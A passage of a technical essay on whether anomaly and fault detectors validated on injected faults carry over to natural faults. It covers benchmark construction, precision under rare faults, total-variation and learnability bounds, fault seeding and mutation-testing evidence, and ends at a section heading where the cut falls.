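# Do detectors validated on injected faults catch naturally occurring novelty?

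## Injected faults, natural faults and how detectors are scored

A detector is a procedure that gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The case may be a card payment, a minute of vibration from a motor, a photograph of a circuit board or the log of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools). Banks, factories, hospitals and computer-security teams all run detectors, but most have very few examples of what a detector should find to test it on. So builders make faults on purpose, called injected faults, put them into sound data or equipment, and count how many the detector flags. A natural fault is one that nobody made for a test.

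Natural faults are scarce. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out that anomalies, which they define as observations that depart considerably from some notion of normal, are often very rare. They add that most data sets don't label anomalies and that some kinds have never occurred before they appear in practice. Some faults, such as aircraft engine failures, are also too dangerous to wait for when testing an alarm.

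Injection methods vary by field. For software, Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026), in *How to spot outliers*, studied six months of daily valuations of credit derivatives at the bank UBS. The records contained no verified failures, so the researchers overwrote some values with eight kinds of error, including a flipped sign, a misplaced decimal point and a figure frozen for three days. An engineer testing a vibration monitor for ball bearings can grind a small pit into a good bearing and run it on a test rig, whereas a natural pit might take years to form. For cameras, Krassnig and Gruber (2025), in *ISP-AD*, collected images from a screen-printing line and ended up with 711 patches with real defects and 245,664 with synthetic ones. For AI agents, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, edited recorded runs so that one step relied on an outdated version of a file, because labelled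 failures of that type are scarce.

### Three uses of an injected fault

Developers inject faults to train a detector, to choose between detectors or set a threshold, and to estimate how much a finished detector will miss. Each use has different requirements for the faults.

Injected faults need the least resemblance to natural ones when they are used for training. One common method for cameras cuts a patch out of a picture of a good product, pastes it back in the wrong place, and trains the detector to tell the altered picture from the original. Few natural defects look like that, but this doesn't matter if the detector learns something that also helps with natural defects, and a separate test can show whether it did.

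Choosing a detector or threshold with injected faults requires more, because the detectors must rank in the same order as they would on natural faults, or the threshold must fall at a sensible level. In the bank study, Peysakhovich and Sieradzki combined several detectors and used the labelled injections to decide, for each data set, whether to average the scores or let the detectors vote. After some trials, they fixed the size of the injected errors at a level that kept them detectable. They also left two kinds of error out of the noisiest data because these looked just like ordinary movements there. These choices are reasonable for comparing detectors, but they make the share of errors caught depend partly on how large the researchers chose to make them.

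Estimating how many faults were missed is the most demanding use of injected faults, and software engineers have a simple formula for it. In *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, McConnell (1997) describes a hypothetical program in which one group has planted 50 bugs. A second group, looking for bugs of any kind, finds 31 of the planted bugs and 600 native ones. If the second group finds native bugs at the same rate as planted ones, 62%, the program began with about 970 native bugs and about 370 remain.

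That conclusion depends entirely on the "if". *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this with 17 independently written programs for the same task, from which the experimenters made 408 versions with one planted error each. Both planted and native errors ranged from easy to hard to find, which the experimenters took as support for the method. That support seems rather weak, because if people can plant errors of any difficulty, the 62% depends on which difficulties they happened to pick. Errors of a single type also differed widely in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a native one.

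### When an injection is not a fault, or is too easy a fault

Testing by perturbation is closely related to fault injection. Testers alter a system's inputs to provoke a failure, for example by rewording a question, removing a document or adding noise, but they don't choose what failure follows. The advantage is that the failure comes partly from the system itself and may be of a kind the testers did not anticipate. The disadvantage is that they can't assume a failure occurred. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) measured how often one did in question-answering systems that retrieve documents, rank them and then write an answer. Among 480 labelled runs with a deliberate disturbance, 83% of the disturbances to retrieval produced a fault at that stage, compared with 48% for ranking and 22% for writing. Labelling all 480 runs as faulty would have penalised a detector for correctly reporting no fault.

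The opposite trouble is an injection artefact: a trace left by the act of injecting, which a detector can learn in place of the fault. Zhao and colleagues ran into one in their own data. Their edit to the agent's record broke a regularity that held in every clean run, and a trivial check for that break alone found all the injected faults. They propose that an injection should count as evidence only if

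- the fault corresponds to a documented way of failing;
- no trivial check of this sort can find it;
- runs with and without the fault otherwise look alike;
- the labels do not depend on any detector;
- human reviewers confirm that the fault is real.

Neither of the two sets of injected faults that Zhao and colleagues built has met all five conditions so far, and they do not count the results on them as evidence. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a less demanding precaution for tests on AI agents. The researchers removed the markers of injection from each record and compared each faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input. They repaired the injection where the intended fault had not appeared. Dropping those cases would have biased the test towards easy faults.

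### Known kinds and novelty

Whether a detector catches natural faults can mean two things. The first is whether it catches natural instances of the kinds of fault that testers injected. For example, a monitor that reacts to a pit ground into a bearing may not react to a pit caused by wear. The second is whether it catches novelty, meaning natural faults of a kind that nobody included when the detector was built or tested.

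For known kinds of fault, whether a detector validated on injected faults also catches natural ones depends heavily on representativeness, which is how closely the injected faults match natural ones in kind, place, frequency and effect. Injected faults can be useful without being representative. Software testers, for instance, make small changes to a program to see whether its test suite detects them, and *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) warns that changes useful for this purpose need not resemble the faults that survive into production. Bug detectors that do well on such artificial bugs can fail on real code.

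*DataTrace* (2026) tests AI agents on tracing a wrong result in a data pipeline back to its cause, with 258 runs on injected faults and 60 runs on ten incidents from real pipelines. The total variation distance between the two mixes of fault families was 1.0, the maximum, which means they had no family in common. The natural incidents were almost all logic mistakes that produced no error message, whereas the injected faults were structural, and some gave an explicit sign of failure. The three language models compared ranked in the same order on both sets, but this is only slightly encouraging because three models can be ranked in only six ways.

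More realistic copies of known faults don't help with novelty, because they contain none of the kinds of fault missing from the list. The bank study shows how much a detector's score depends on that list. All six of its statistical methods missed every frozen value, because yesterday's valuation repeated today looks like a normal valuation. A one-line rule that flags any figure identical to the previous day's caught them all. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki thought of frozen values because they drew on records of past incidents and their knowledge of such systems. If they hadn't, the statistical methods would have scored better in the test but would still have missed frozen values in use.

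Researchers usually substitute for novelty with a held-out fault type, which they keep out of training and tuning and use only in the final test. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, call the types a detector has seen in training gray swans and the unseen types black swans. In their tests, a detector trained on ten examples of known floor-tile defects did worse on unseen defects than one trained on good tiles alone. Training on faults can therefore help a detector catch seen types but make it worse at catching unseen ones, and an average score over both would hide the difference. Held-out types are still only a substitute for novelty, because someone had already recorded them.

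### Three ways to build a benchmark

Ruff and colleagues sort the existing test sets for anomaly detection into three groups, according to where the anomalies come from.

*Relabelled classes.* Researchers take a collection made for another purpose, such as photographs sorted into ten categories, and treat one category as normal and the rest as anomalies. This takes little effort and gives plenty of cases. But if cats are normal and every anomaly is a dog, the set may leave out simple low-level faults such as image noise. Ding and colleagues add that such anomalies differ plainly from the normal cases, while a crack in a product or a lesion in a scan usually differs only slightly.

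Researchers who generate *synthetic anomalies* can control their number and kind. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, fit a statistical model to the normal records in a table and then distort the model in four ways. One distortion spreads the records more widely around their usual neighbourhood, and another removes the dependence between columns. This control lets researchers see which detectors respond to which kinds of anomaly. The weakness, according to Ruff and colleagues, is that what real anomalies look like may be unknown or hard to reproduce.

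Ruff and colleagues call it the ideal case when anomalies occurred naturally in the data and an expert labelled them. Such datasets are small and expensive, and natural anomalies can vary more widely and more subtly than the ones they contain. Experts can also label only the faults they recognise, so the faults they miss are recorded as normal.

A dataset labelled "real" can also contain injected faults. Krassnig and Gruber list the defects in MVTec, a very popular set of product photographs, as hand-made, along with those of several successors. The scratches are physical, but they are injected faults because somebody made them for the test. Ruff and colleagues nevertheless put MVTec in the real group, and Ding and colleagues count it among sets with natural anomalies.

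### The measures

Four measures recur in this subject. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of faulty cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of sound cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are faulty. All three depend on the detector's threshold. The fourth measure, AUROC, is independent of the threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. This area equals the chance that a random faulty case scores higher than a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

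Precision differs from the others in that it also depends on how common faults are. If π is the share of cases that are faulty,

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

Take a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and run it on 20,000 cases in two settings.

| | Half the cases faulty | One case in 2,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases | 10,000 | 10 |
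| Faulty cases flagged | 9,000 | 9 |
| Sound cases flagged | 100 | about 200 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 4.3% |

The detector is the same in both columns. About 99 in 100 alarms are right on the half-faulty test set, but only about 4 in 100 are right in the field. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, drops from 0.94 to 0.08.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to computer break-in alarms. He supposed a small office network that writes a million log records a day, twenty of which come from two break-ins. Even a detector that flagged all twenty would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would check the alarms.

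Test sets with injected faults seldom come near such proportions. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving AI agents. In the test sets that mixed faulty and sound cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were faulty. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 0.076 if 2% of sessions were under attack, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. The choice of sound cases mattered about as much. Precision was 0.117 when the sound cases were all ordinary sessions and 0.039 when they were all "hard negatives", sound sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a set of agent runs of which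 87% had failed, and states that no real deployment has such a failure rate.

This part of the problem is at least correctable. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's results on three pools of data. In two of them, the great majority of cases were positive and the detector's average precision was 0.955. In the third, about one case in ten was positive and precision was 0.183. The formula above predicted 0.177 from the third pool's recall and share of positives.

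AUROC does not depend on the share of faulty cases, so it avoids this difficulty but also does not show when false alarms would far outnumber real faults. Ruff and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when faults are very rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that correcting any mistake in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more when the mistake is near the top. They argue that the choice should depend on how the detector will be used, however rare faults are. For example, a team that can read only the ten highest-scoring cases a day has reason to care most about the top of the ranking. AUPRC is also hard to compare across test sets, because the score for random guessing equals the share of faulty cases in each set.

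A perfect AUROC on one kind of fault does not guarantee a high score on another. Ruff and colleagues tested nine detection methods on images of handwritten digits with fifteen kinds of synthetic corruption. All nine scored at least 0.999 on digits with inverted stripes, but their scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.80 on resized digits.

Relying on injected faults casts more doubt on recall than on the other quantities in the precision formula. A team can measure the false positive rate on its own ordinary traffic, where faults are too rare to affect the figure much, and it can often roughly estimate how common faults are. But it can't measure recall without faults. Suppose the 90% recall in the example came from injected faults and recall on natural ones is really 45%. Precision in the field then falls from 4.3% to 2.2%. A team already handling many false alarms could easily overlook that drop,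 and the additional missed faults produce no alarms to count.

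## Theory: when a score on injected faults carries over

Recall can fall from 90% on injected faults to 45% on natural ones only if the two populations differ considerably. A short inequality gives the minimum difference.

### The total variation bound

Fix a detector and its threshold, and let A be the set of all cases that it flags. Write I(A) for the probability that a random injected fault lies in A, and N(A) for the probability that a random natural fault does. I(A) is then the detector's recall on injected faults and N(A) its recall on natural ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in probability that any set of cases can show:

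TV(I, N) = the maximum of |I(B) − N(B)| over all sets of cases B.

A is one of the sets B, so

|recall on injected faults − recall on natural faults| ≤ TV(I, N).

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. A fall from 90% to 45% needs a distance of at least 0.45.

When cases fall into a few categories, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the injected and natural shares. Suppose a team injects four kinds of fault in equal numbers, while natural faults divide into 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The differences are 25, 5, 10 and 20 points, so the distance is 0.30. If injected and natural faults of the same kind were otherwise alike, 90% recall on the injected faults would guarantee at least 60% on the natural ones. In practice, faults of the same kind also differ, which can only increase the distance. At a distance of 1, as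 in the *DataTrace* test of AI agents, the bound is consistent with any recall on the natural faults.

The bound describes the worst case. A detector's score would drop by the full distance between the two distributions if it flagged exactly the cases that are more common among injected faults than among natural ones. Most detectors should lose less, and a few may do better on natural faults.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a more general version for classifiers trained on one population and used on another. They also explain that the distance has limited practical use because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, no two vibration recordings match exactly, so the set of 1,000 injected recordings in a sample contains all of that sample and none of the natural one, even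 if both samples came from the same source.

They instead consider only the sets that some limited family of classifiers can pick out. One can estimate this weaker distance by training a classifier from the family to tell the two samples apart. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the estimated distance. The guarantee still requires a lot of data, and how much depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can split into two groups in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and 1,000 cases from each population, their formula gives a margin of error of about 1.1 at 95% confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2.

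Ben-David and colleagues need only unlabelled cases from the new population to estimate its distance from the original one, and a bank or factory has plenty of these. But nearly all of them are free of faults, and the distance that matters here is between injected faults and natural ones. Estimating that distance requires a sample of natural faults, and a team that has one can run the detector on it and measure recall directly.

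A better training method can't remove the difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies algorithms that receive labelled cases from an old population and unlabelled cases from a new one. No algorithm is guaranteed to succeed unless the populations are hard to tell apart using the given family of classifiers and some single classifier does well on both. This is true even if every possible case has the same label in both populations.

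One of their examples uses evenly spaced points on a line. Every other point belongs to the old population and is labelled 0, and the points between belong to the new population and are labelled 1. If the points are close together, every interval holds nearly the same share of each population. Yet a cut-off that makes no mistakes on the old population is wrong almost everywhere on the new one. Unlabelled data therefore can't show that one classifier suits both populations, even if it shows that they look alike.

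### Kinds of fault that nobody injected

The part of the distance that comes from novelty is easy to isolate. Let w be the share of natural faults whose kind is missing from the injected set. Then

recall on natural faults = (1 − w) × recall on represented kinds + w × recall on the other kinds.

If recall is 99% on the represented kinds of fault and 20% on the rest, and w = 30%, then recall on natural faults is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.753. A detector that catches 99% of injected faults would therefore miss about a quarter of natural ones. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the detector does as well on natural faults of a represented kind as on the injected copies.

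Injecting more faults of the same kinds does not measure how well a detector catches other kinds. Suppose two detectors agree on every case of an injected kind, but one flags every other fault and the other flags none. Their results on injected faults are identical, whether the team injects a hundred or a billion, yet their recall on natural faults is 99.3% and 69.3%. This 30-point gap is the full range of natural recall consistent with the injected results, and it equals w, the share of natural faults whose kinds were not injected.

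This agrees with the total variation bound. If the injected faults copy the represented kinds perfectly, in the right proportions, the distance between injected and natural faults is w. Better copies can reduce the distance to w but no further, and only adding new kinds to the list reduces w.

Injected tests don't reveal w either. A team could estimate it by freezing its list of fault kinds on some date and counting how many later incidents fall outside the list, though this omits incidents that nobody noticed. There is little reason to expect any list to be complete. Ruff and colleagues explain that anomaly detection usually assumes that normal data concentrate in a small region, but anomalies need not be concentrated anywhere.

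### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a detector catches all 300 injected faults in a test. If its true miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is just under 1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that recall is above about 99%. The general shortcut, called the rule of three, is that after n successes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n if n is more than about thirty.

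The calculation applies only to the distribution from which the 300 faults came. It also assumes that the faults are independent, which injected faults often are not. If a team makes 300 faults by varying ten templates, and all variants of a template succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent cases. From ten successes out of ten, we can conclude only that recall is above 74%.

Catching ten out of ten natural faults would give the same 74%, but for recall on natural faults. In the example with w = 30%, even a perfect score on unlimited injected faults guarantees no more than 70% recall on natural ones. Ten natural faults can therefore support a stronger guarantee than any number of injected ones, if they are independent and typical of future faults. The second condition may be hard to meet, because a team knows about only the natural faults that somebody noticed.

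### Fault seeding

In the 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM suggested fault seeding, the method in McConnell's example of the 50 planted bugs. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, compares the method to counting wildlife. Biologists catch, tag and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose a tester who doesn't know which bugs are seeded finds 80 of 100 seeded bugs and 40 real ones. If real bugs are as likely to be found as seeded ones, the 40 are 80% of the real bugs, so the program began with 50 and 10 remain. If real bugs are only half as likely to be found, the 40 are 40% of them, so the program began with 100 and 60 remain. In that case, assuming the two kinds are equally likely to be found underestimates the original number of real bugs by a factor of two and the number remaining by a factor of six.

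Small counts make the estimate of the number of original bugs unstable, even when recall is the same on seeded and real bugs. An example in the 1977 report has 80 original bugs, 20 seeded ones and a tester who finds 25 bugs in total. If five of the 25 are seeded, the estimate is exactly 80. If four are, it is 105, and if six are, it is 63.

There are several replies to the objection that detectability is not equal:

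- **Group the faults.** Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, suggest sorting faults into more homogeneous groups, before or after testing. Two of the models in the 1977 report do something similar with categories of difficulty. They assume that engineers can assign each bug to its category once it appears. A category with no seeded bugs still has no measured recall, so grouping doesn't help with novelty.
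- **Correct by a known ratio.** According to Lloyd and colleagues, estimates can perform well if the detection rates of seeded and real faults have a constant ratio that the team knows. In the example above, knowing that the ratio was one half would have given the correct total of 100. But the ratio has to come from a program whose real bugs are already known, and it must carry over to the new program.
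- **Use only real faults.** Two people can search the same program independently. If one finds t bugs, the other finds s, and c are common to both, the estimated total is s × t / c. Nobody injects anything, so there is no gap between injected and real bugs.

Estimating the number of faults from two searches still requires an assumption about detectability. Suppose there are 100 real faults, 50 easy and 50 hard, and two detectors each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, independently within each group. Each detector finds 50 faults and they share about 41, so the formula gives a total of 61. This estimate is too low because easy faults make up nearly all of the overlap, which makes the search look more complete than it was. The 1977 report describes this bias and the opposite one, which occurs when two testers use very different techniques, making the overlap too small and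 the estimate too high.

Statisticians have models that relax the assumption. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes four models for software inspections, which differ in whether they allow some defects to be easier to find than others and some inspectors to be more skilled than others. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) recommends allowing for differences between defects. It also reports an attempt to correct the estimates using their errors in earlier inspections, but this ran into theoretical limits, which the data confirmed. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the undercount could be substantial.

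Seeding also adds to the work of testing. Lloyd and colleagues assumed that seeded and real faults are equally detectable and that each detection takes the same effort. A small amount of seeding greatly improved the estimate when testing was brief. Once testers had found about two thirds of the faults, seeding brought no gain, because the effort of the extra detections offset the added precision.

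### When the ranking survives

A team choosing between detectors needs only their ranking to carry over from injected faults to natural ones. This can happen even when every detector scores lower on natural faults. Suppose three detectors are tested on both kinds of fault, and 90% of the injected faults are easy to detect but only 30% of the natural faults are.

| Detector | Recall on easy faults | Recall on hard faults | Recall on injected faults | Recall on natural faults |
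|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| B | 85% | 20% | 78.5% | 39.5% |
| C | 100% | 10% | 91.0% | 37.0% |

A and B both lose more than 30 points, but A stays ahead of B and would do so under any mixture of easy and hard faults, because it is better on both. C comes first on injected faults and last on natural ones because it is slightly better than A on easy faults and much worse on hard ones. C beats A only when more than about 86% of the faults are easy.

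Rankings are therefore most likely to carry over to natural faults when one detector is better on every kind of fault, for example because it picks up the same signal with less noise. They are least likely to carry over when detectors have different strengths, so a team comparing such detectors should look at recall for each kind of fault before the average. If natural faults include a third kind that nobody injected, even A's lead over B might not hold.

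The total variation distance also gives a weak guarantee for rankings, because the difference in recall between two detectors can change by up to twice that distance. With a distance of 0.30, one detector would need to lead by more than 60 percentage points on injected faults to be certain of leading on natural ones. If rankings carry over in practice, it is probably because detectors that do well on some kinds of fault tend to do well on others, which only experiments can establish.

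### How injection artefacts inflate scores

So far the injected faults have been genuine faults of the wrong kinds or in the wrong proportions. An injection artefact can spoil a test even when the fault is a perfect copy. Suppose that a share a of injected faults carry some trace of the injection, that the detector flags every case with this trace, and that it catches a share q of faults by the fault itself. Then

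recall on injected faults = a + (1 − a) × q.

If 90% of the injected faults have the trace, and the detector catches all of those but only 30% of the rest, its recall in the test is 93%. Natural faults have no such trace, so the detector has to recognize the fault itself, and its recall on them is 30%. Precision and AUROC in the test don't reveal this drop. Sound cases also lack the trace, so the false positive rate stays low and both measures look excellent.

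Training on injected faults makes a detector more likely to rely on traces of the injection. The faults may vary widely, but if one tool made them all, it leaves the same trace every time. That trace may then be the easiest way to separate faulty from sound cases, and training will favour it. Such traces include the sharp edge of a pasted patch, the compression noise of an image saved twice, and a timestamp that doesn't fit its neighbours. Zhao and colleagues found another, a broken regularity, in their edited agent records.

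Two common precautions offer less protection than they seem to. Training only on fault-free cases doesn't remove the problem, because the trace left by injection is itself abnormal and the detector may flag it. Holding out a fault type for testing doesn't help either if the same tool injected every type, because the held-out faults carry the trace that the detector learned from the others.

A better control is a sham injection, which puts fault-free cases through the same procedure without adding a fault. For images, this could mean cutting out a patch, pasting it back in place and saving the file. A detector that flags the sham cases is reacting to the procedure. Sham cases can't reveal traces that appear only with a fault, such as the edge of a misplaced patch. If the team has some natural faults of the same kind, it can also train a classifier to tell them from the injected ones, as in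 Ben-David and colleagues' estimate of distance. Any feature the classifier relies on may be an artefact of the injection.

### Learning to catch novelty from sound cases alone

Many detectors learn only from sound cases and flag whatever departs from them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no training method can make this work for every possible departure. If one could, it would matter little which faults the team injected for the test.

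In this set-up, an algorithm receives a sample of normal cases. It must then classify cases from a mixture in which an unknown share comes from another distribution it has never seen. Its risk is its average loss on that mixture, counting both false alarms and misses. Learnability is defined for a given family of detectors and a given collection of possible pairs of normal and novel distributions. The problem is learnable if a single algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk any detector in the family can achieve as the sample grows, at a common rate for every pair in the collection.

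If the collection includes all possible pairs, the problem is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice of what to flag, because of overlap, where some cases could be either normal or novel. It is best to pass these cases when novelty is rare and flag them when it is common, but the algorithm gets the same normal sample either way, so it can't determine which to do. The amount of overlap depends partly on what data the detector uses. In the bank study, a frozen valuation looks normal until a rule compares it with the previous day's.

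Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that the problem remains unlearnable if the following three conditions hold:

- the family has a finite VC dimension, which in ordinary classification is normally enough for learning;
- for every possible case, some detector in the family would flag it;
- there is no limit on how many distinct cases a detector in the family can accept as normal.

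For standard fully connected neural networks, they find that the problem without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite in principle, but so large that this offers little practical reassurance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so switching to that measure doesn't avoid the problem.

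Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and add several positive ones. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection is learnable whenever the family contains a perfect detector and is simple enough for ordinary classification. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove this with a family in which each detector accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. Novel cases can all fall on the excluded number, and no finite sample of normal cases reveals which number that is. They also show that if a share α of test cases is novel, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of normal and novel distributions that don't overlap. This bound is 25% when half the test cases are novel.

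Their positive results come partly from a more lenient definition. The strict definition requires a sample size that the team can fix in advance for all pairs of distributions, while the lenient one lets the algorithm keep sampling until it has enough, with no preset limit. The table gives their results for cases without overlap.

| Further restriction | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
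| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known minimum size separates normal from novel cases | Possible | Possible if the width of the normal region has a known limit |
| Normal cases, or novel ones, have a density with a known degree of smoothness | Possible | Possible if the width of the normal region has a known limit |
| The normal region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
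| The normal region is convex and normal cases have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

If a gap of more than τ separates every novel case from every normal one, the detector can accept whatever lies within a distance τ of a training case and flag the rest. It then never accepts a novel case, and its false alarms become rarer as the training sample fills the normal region. Smoothness has a similar effect because it prevents novel cases from concentrating right beside the normal ones.

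Fang and colleagues also show that when there are finitely many possible normal distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each normal distribution has a single detector that is close to the best possible against every kind of novelty that might accompany it.

These theorems concern guarantees against every novelty in a collection. A detector without such a guarantee may still catch most of the faults that actually occur, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. But these properties partly concern faults that nobody has seen, which is a problem for tests with injected faults. Injected faults may have the properties only because the testers made the faults large, as the bank researchers did when they kept their errors at a detectable size. A high score then shows that the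 detector handles faults far from normal, while a natural fault may be much closer to normal.

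## Software experiments: injected bugs against real bugs

Software is unusually well suited to comparing injected faults with natural ones because developers keep a history of their programs. When they fix a bug, the history holds the program just before and just after the fix, so researchers can undo the fix and recover a natural fault. They have used such faults to check whether injected bugs resemble real ones, and to run the same detector on both.

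### Faults that testing would have caught

Engineers inject faults into software partly to learn how well a system copes when one of its components fails. Natella's doctoral thesis on the subject describes early tools that overwrote a value in memory or in a processor register while the program was running. This imitates failing hardware, but a programmer's mistake can span several statements and disturb the program in more complicated ways. In an experiment published in 2000, one such tool, Xception, could not emulate about 44% of the real software faults.

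Later tools alter the program itself. G-SWFIT, the most advanced of them when Natella wrote, searches the machine code for patterns that correspond to constructs in the source code and edits them to imitate common programming mistakes. Its thirteen edits include leaving out a function call, leaving out an "if" check and passing the wrong variable to a function. Its developers chose these mistakes from records of faults in open-source and commercial software, and added rules to keep the edits plausible. For example, the tool deletes a function call only if the program doesn't use the result and the call's block contains other statements.

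Injected faults of a realistic kind can still be unrealistic in other ways. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments with G-SWFIT on three real systems. Up to 72% of the injected faults did not represent the faults that remain in finished software, because the regression tests, which developers rerun after each change, consistently caught them. The share of representative faults also differed between files and functions, so a fault's location mattered as well as its kind. The researchers propose a classifier that automatically removes unrepresentative faults.

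The problem was much smaller in an earlier study of a database system, *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010). It injected over 40,000 faults and concluded that 15% would not realistically have escaped testing. The share seems to vary a great deal between systems, although the two studies may also have judged the faults differently. Either way, the unrepresentative faults are the ones that are easy to catch, and they will rarely be present in the released software a detector runs on.

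The mix of fault kinds also affects the results. Natella's thesis describes a study of how often operating system crashes corrupted data on disk, based on thirteen kinds of injected fault. With equal weight for each kind, the rate was 1.08%. Weighting the same results by the fault frequencies of IBM's MVS operating system gave a rate of 0.18%, and using the frequencies of a Tandem system gave 1.25%. The margins of error are wide, but the MVS and Tandem rates probably differ because synchronization faults, in which parallel tasks interfere with one another, made up 63.5% of the MVS weights and none of the Tandem weights.

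*Do Injected Faults Cause Real Failures?* (2014) compares the crashes caused by injected faults with real crashes, instead of comparing the faults themselves. The researchers collected 43,742 crash logs from real Linux systems, injected 50,000 faults into the Linux file system and ran a workload 71,470 times. They compared the causes of the crashes, the system calls that crashed and the modules involved, and tentatively concluded that the injected failures did not represent real ones. They suspected that either the faults or the workload was responsible. Some mismatch was likely anyway, because real crashes can begin anywhere in Linux and all the injected faults were in the file system.

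### Mutants and the faults they stand for

Software testers inject faults by creating mutants, which are copies of a program, each with one small change made automatically, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign replaced by a minus sign. The detector is the program's test suite, which flags a version of the program if at least one test fails. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it flags, which is its recall on injected faults.

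Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined whether this score indicates how well tests detect real faults. They started with 1,179 changes that developers of five Java programs had marked as bug fixes, and kept 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. They made 230,000 mutants by replacing constants and operators, modifying branch conditions and deleting statements.

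The main question was whether each real fault is coupled to some of the mutants. A real fault is coupled to a set of mutants if a test that detects all of those mutants also detects the real fault. If most real faults are coupled to mutants, tests written to catch mutants will also catch most real faults.

To check this, Just and colleagues compared pairs of test suites that differed only in a single test that exposed the real fault. They counted the fault as coupled if the suite with that test also caught more mutants. Of the 357 faults, 262 (73%) were coupled. The link was often weak. When the added test did not reach any new statements in the program, it caught two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests caught none.

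The researchers read through each of the other 95 faults. They judged that stronger versions of the usual changes would have covered 25 of them and that new types of change would have covered 7. For the remaining 63, they saw no suitable type of change. In 37 of these, the algorithm itself was wrong, and the developers had rewritten or modified it. Others involved extra code or a call to the wrong one of two related functions. In one case, a table held the code for the wrong accented letter, and a mutant could have imitated the mistake only by inserting that same wrong code.

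These counts give a rare estimate of w, the share of natural faults whose kind is missing from the injected set. The share was 27% for the usual mutants and would still have been about 18% after every improvement the researchers could suggest. A suite with a perfect mutation score may miss fewer than 27% of real faults, since a test may catch an uncoupled fault by luck, but the score is no reason to expect that. The estimate of w may be too low, because all 357 faults were ones that developers had already found, repaired and exposed with a test.

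Mutants worked better for comparing test suites. Just and colleagues automatically generated 35,141 suites and looked at 194 real faults that some suites caught and others missed. A suite that runs more of the program catches more mutants and more real faults, so they counted only mutants in code that both suites had reached. For 182 of the 194 faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it. The effect was moderate to large. The probability that a suite that caught a given fault had a higher score than one that missed it averaged 0.66 to 0.81, depending on the program, and can be read like an AUROC.

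For faults not coupled to any mutant, however, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection was negligible or negative. Ranking test suites by mutation score is therefore useful for the kinds of fault that mutants imitate but of little use for others.

Injected faults can also be too hard to detect. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. According to Just and colleagues, only one program in that study contained real faults, 38 in about 5,900 lines of code. They add that a later replication with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation for the same program. The evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to assume that a score on injected faults always overestimates how well a detector finds real ones.

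### Fuzzers and bugs near the main path

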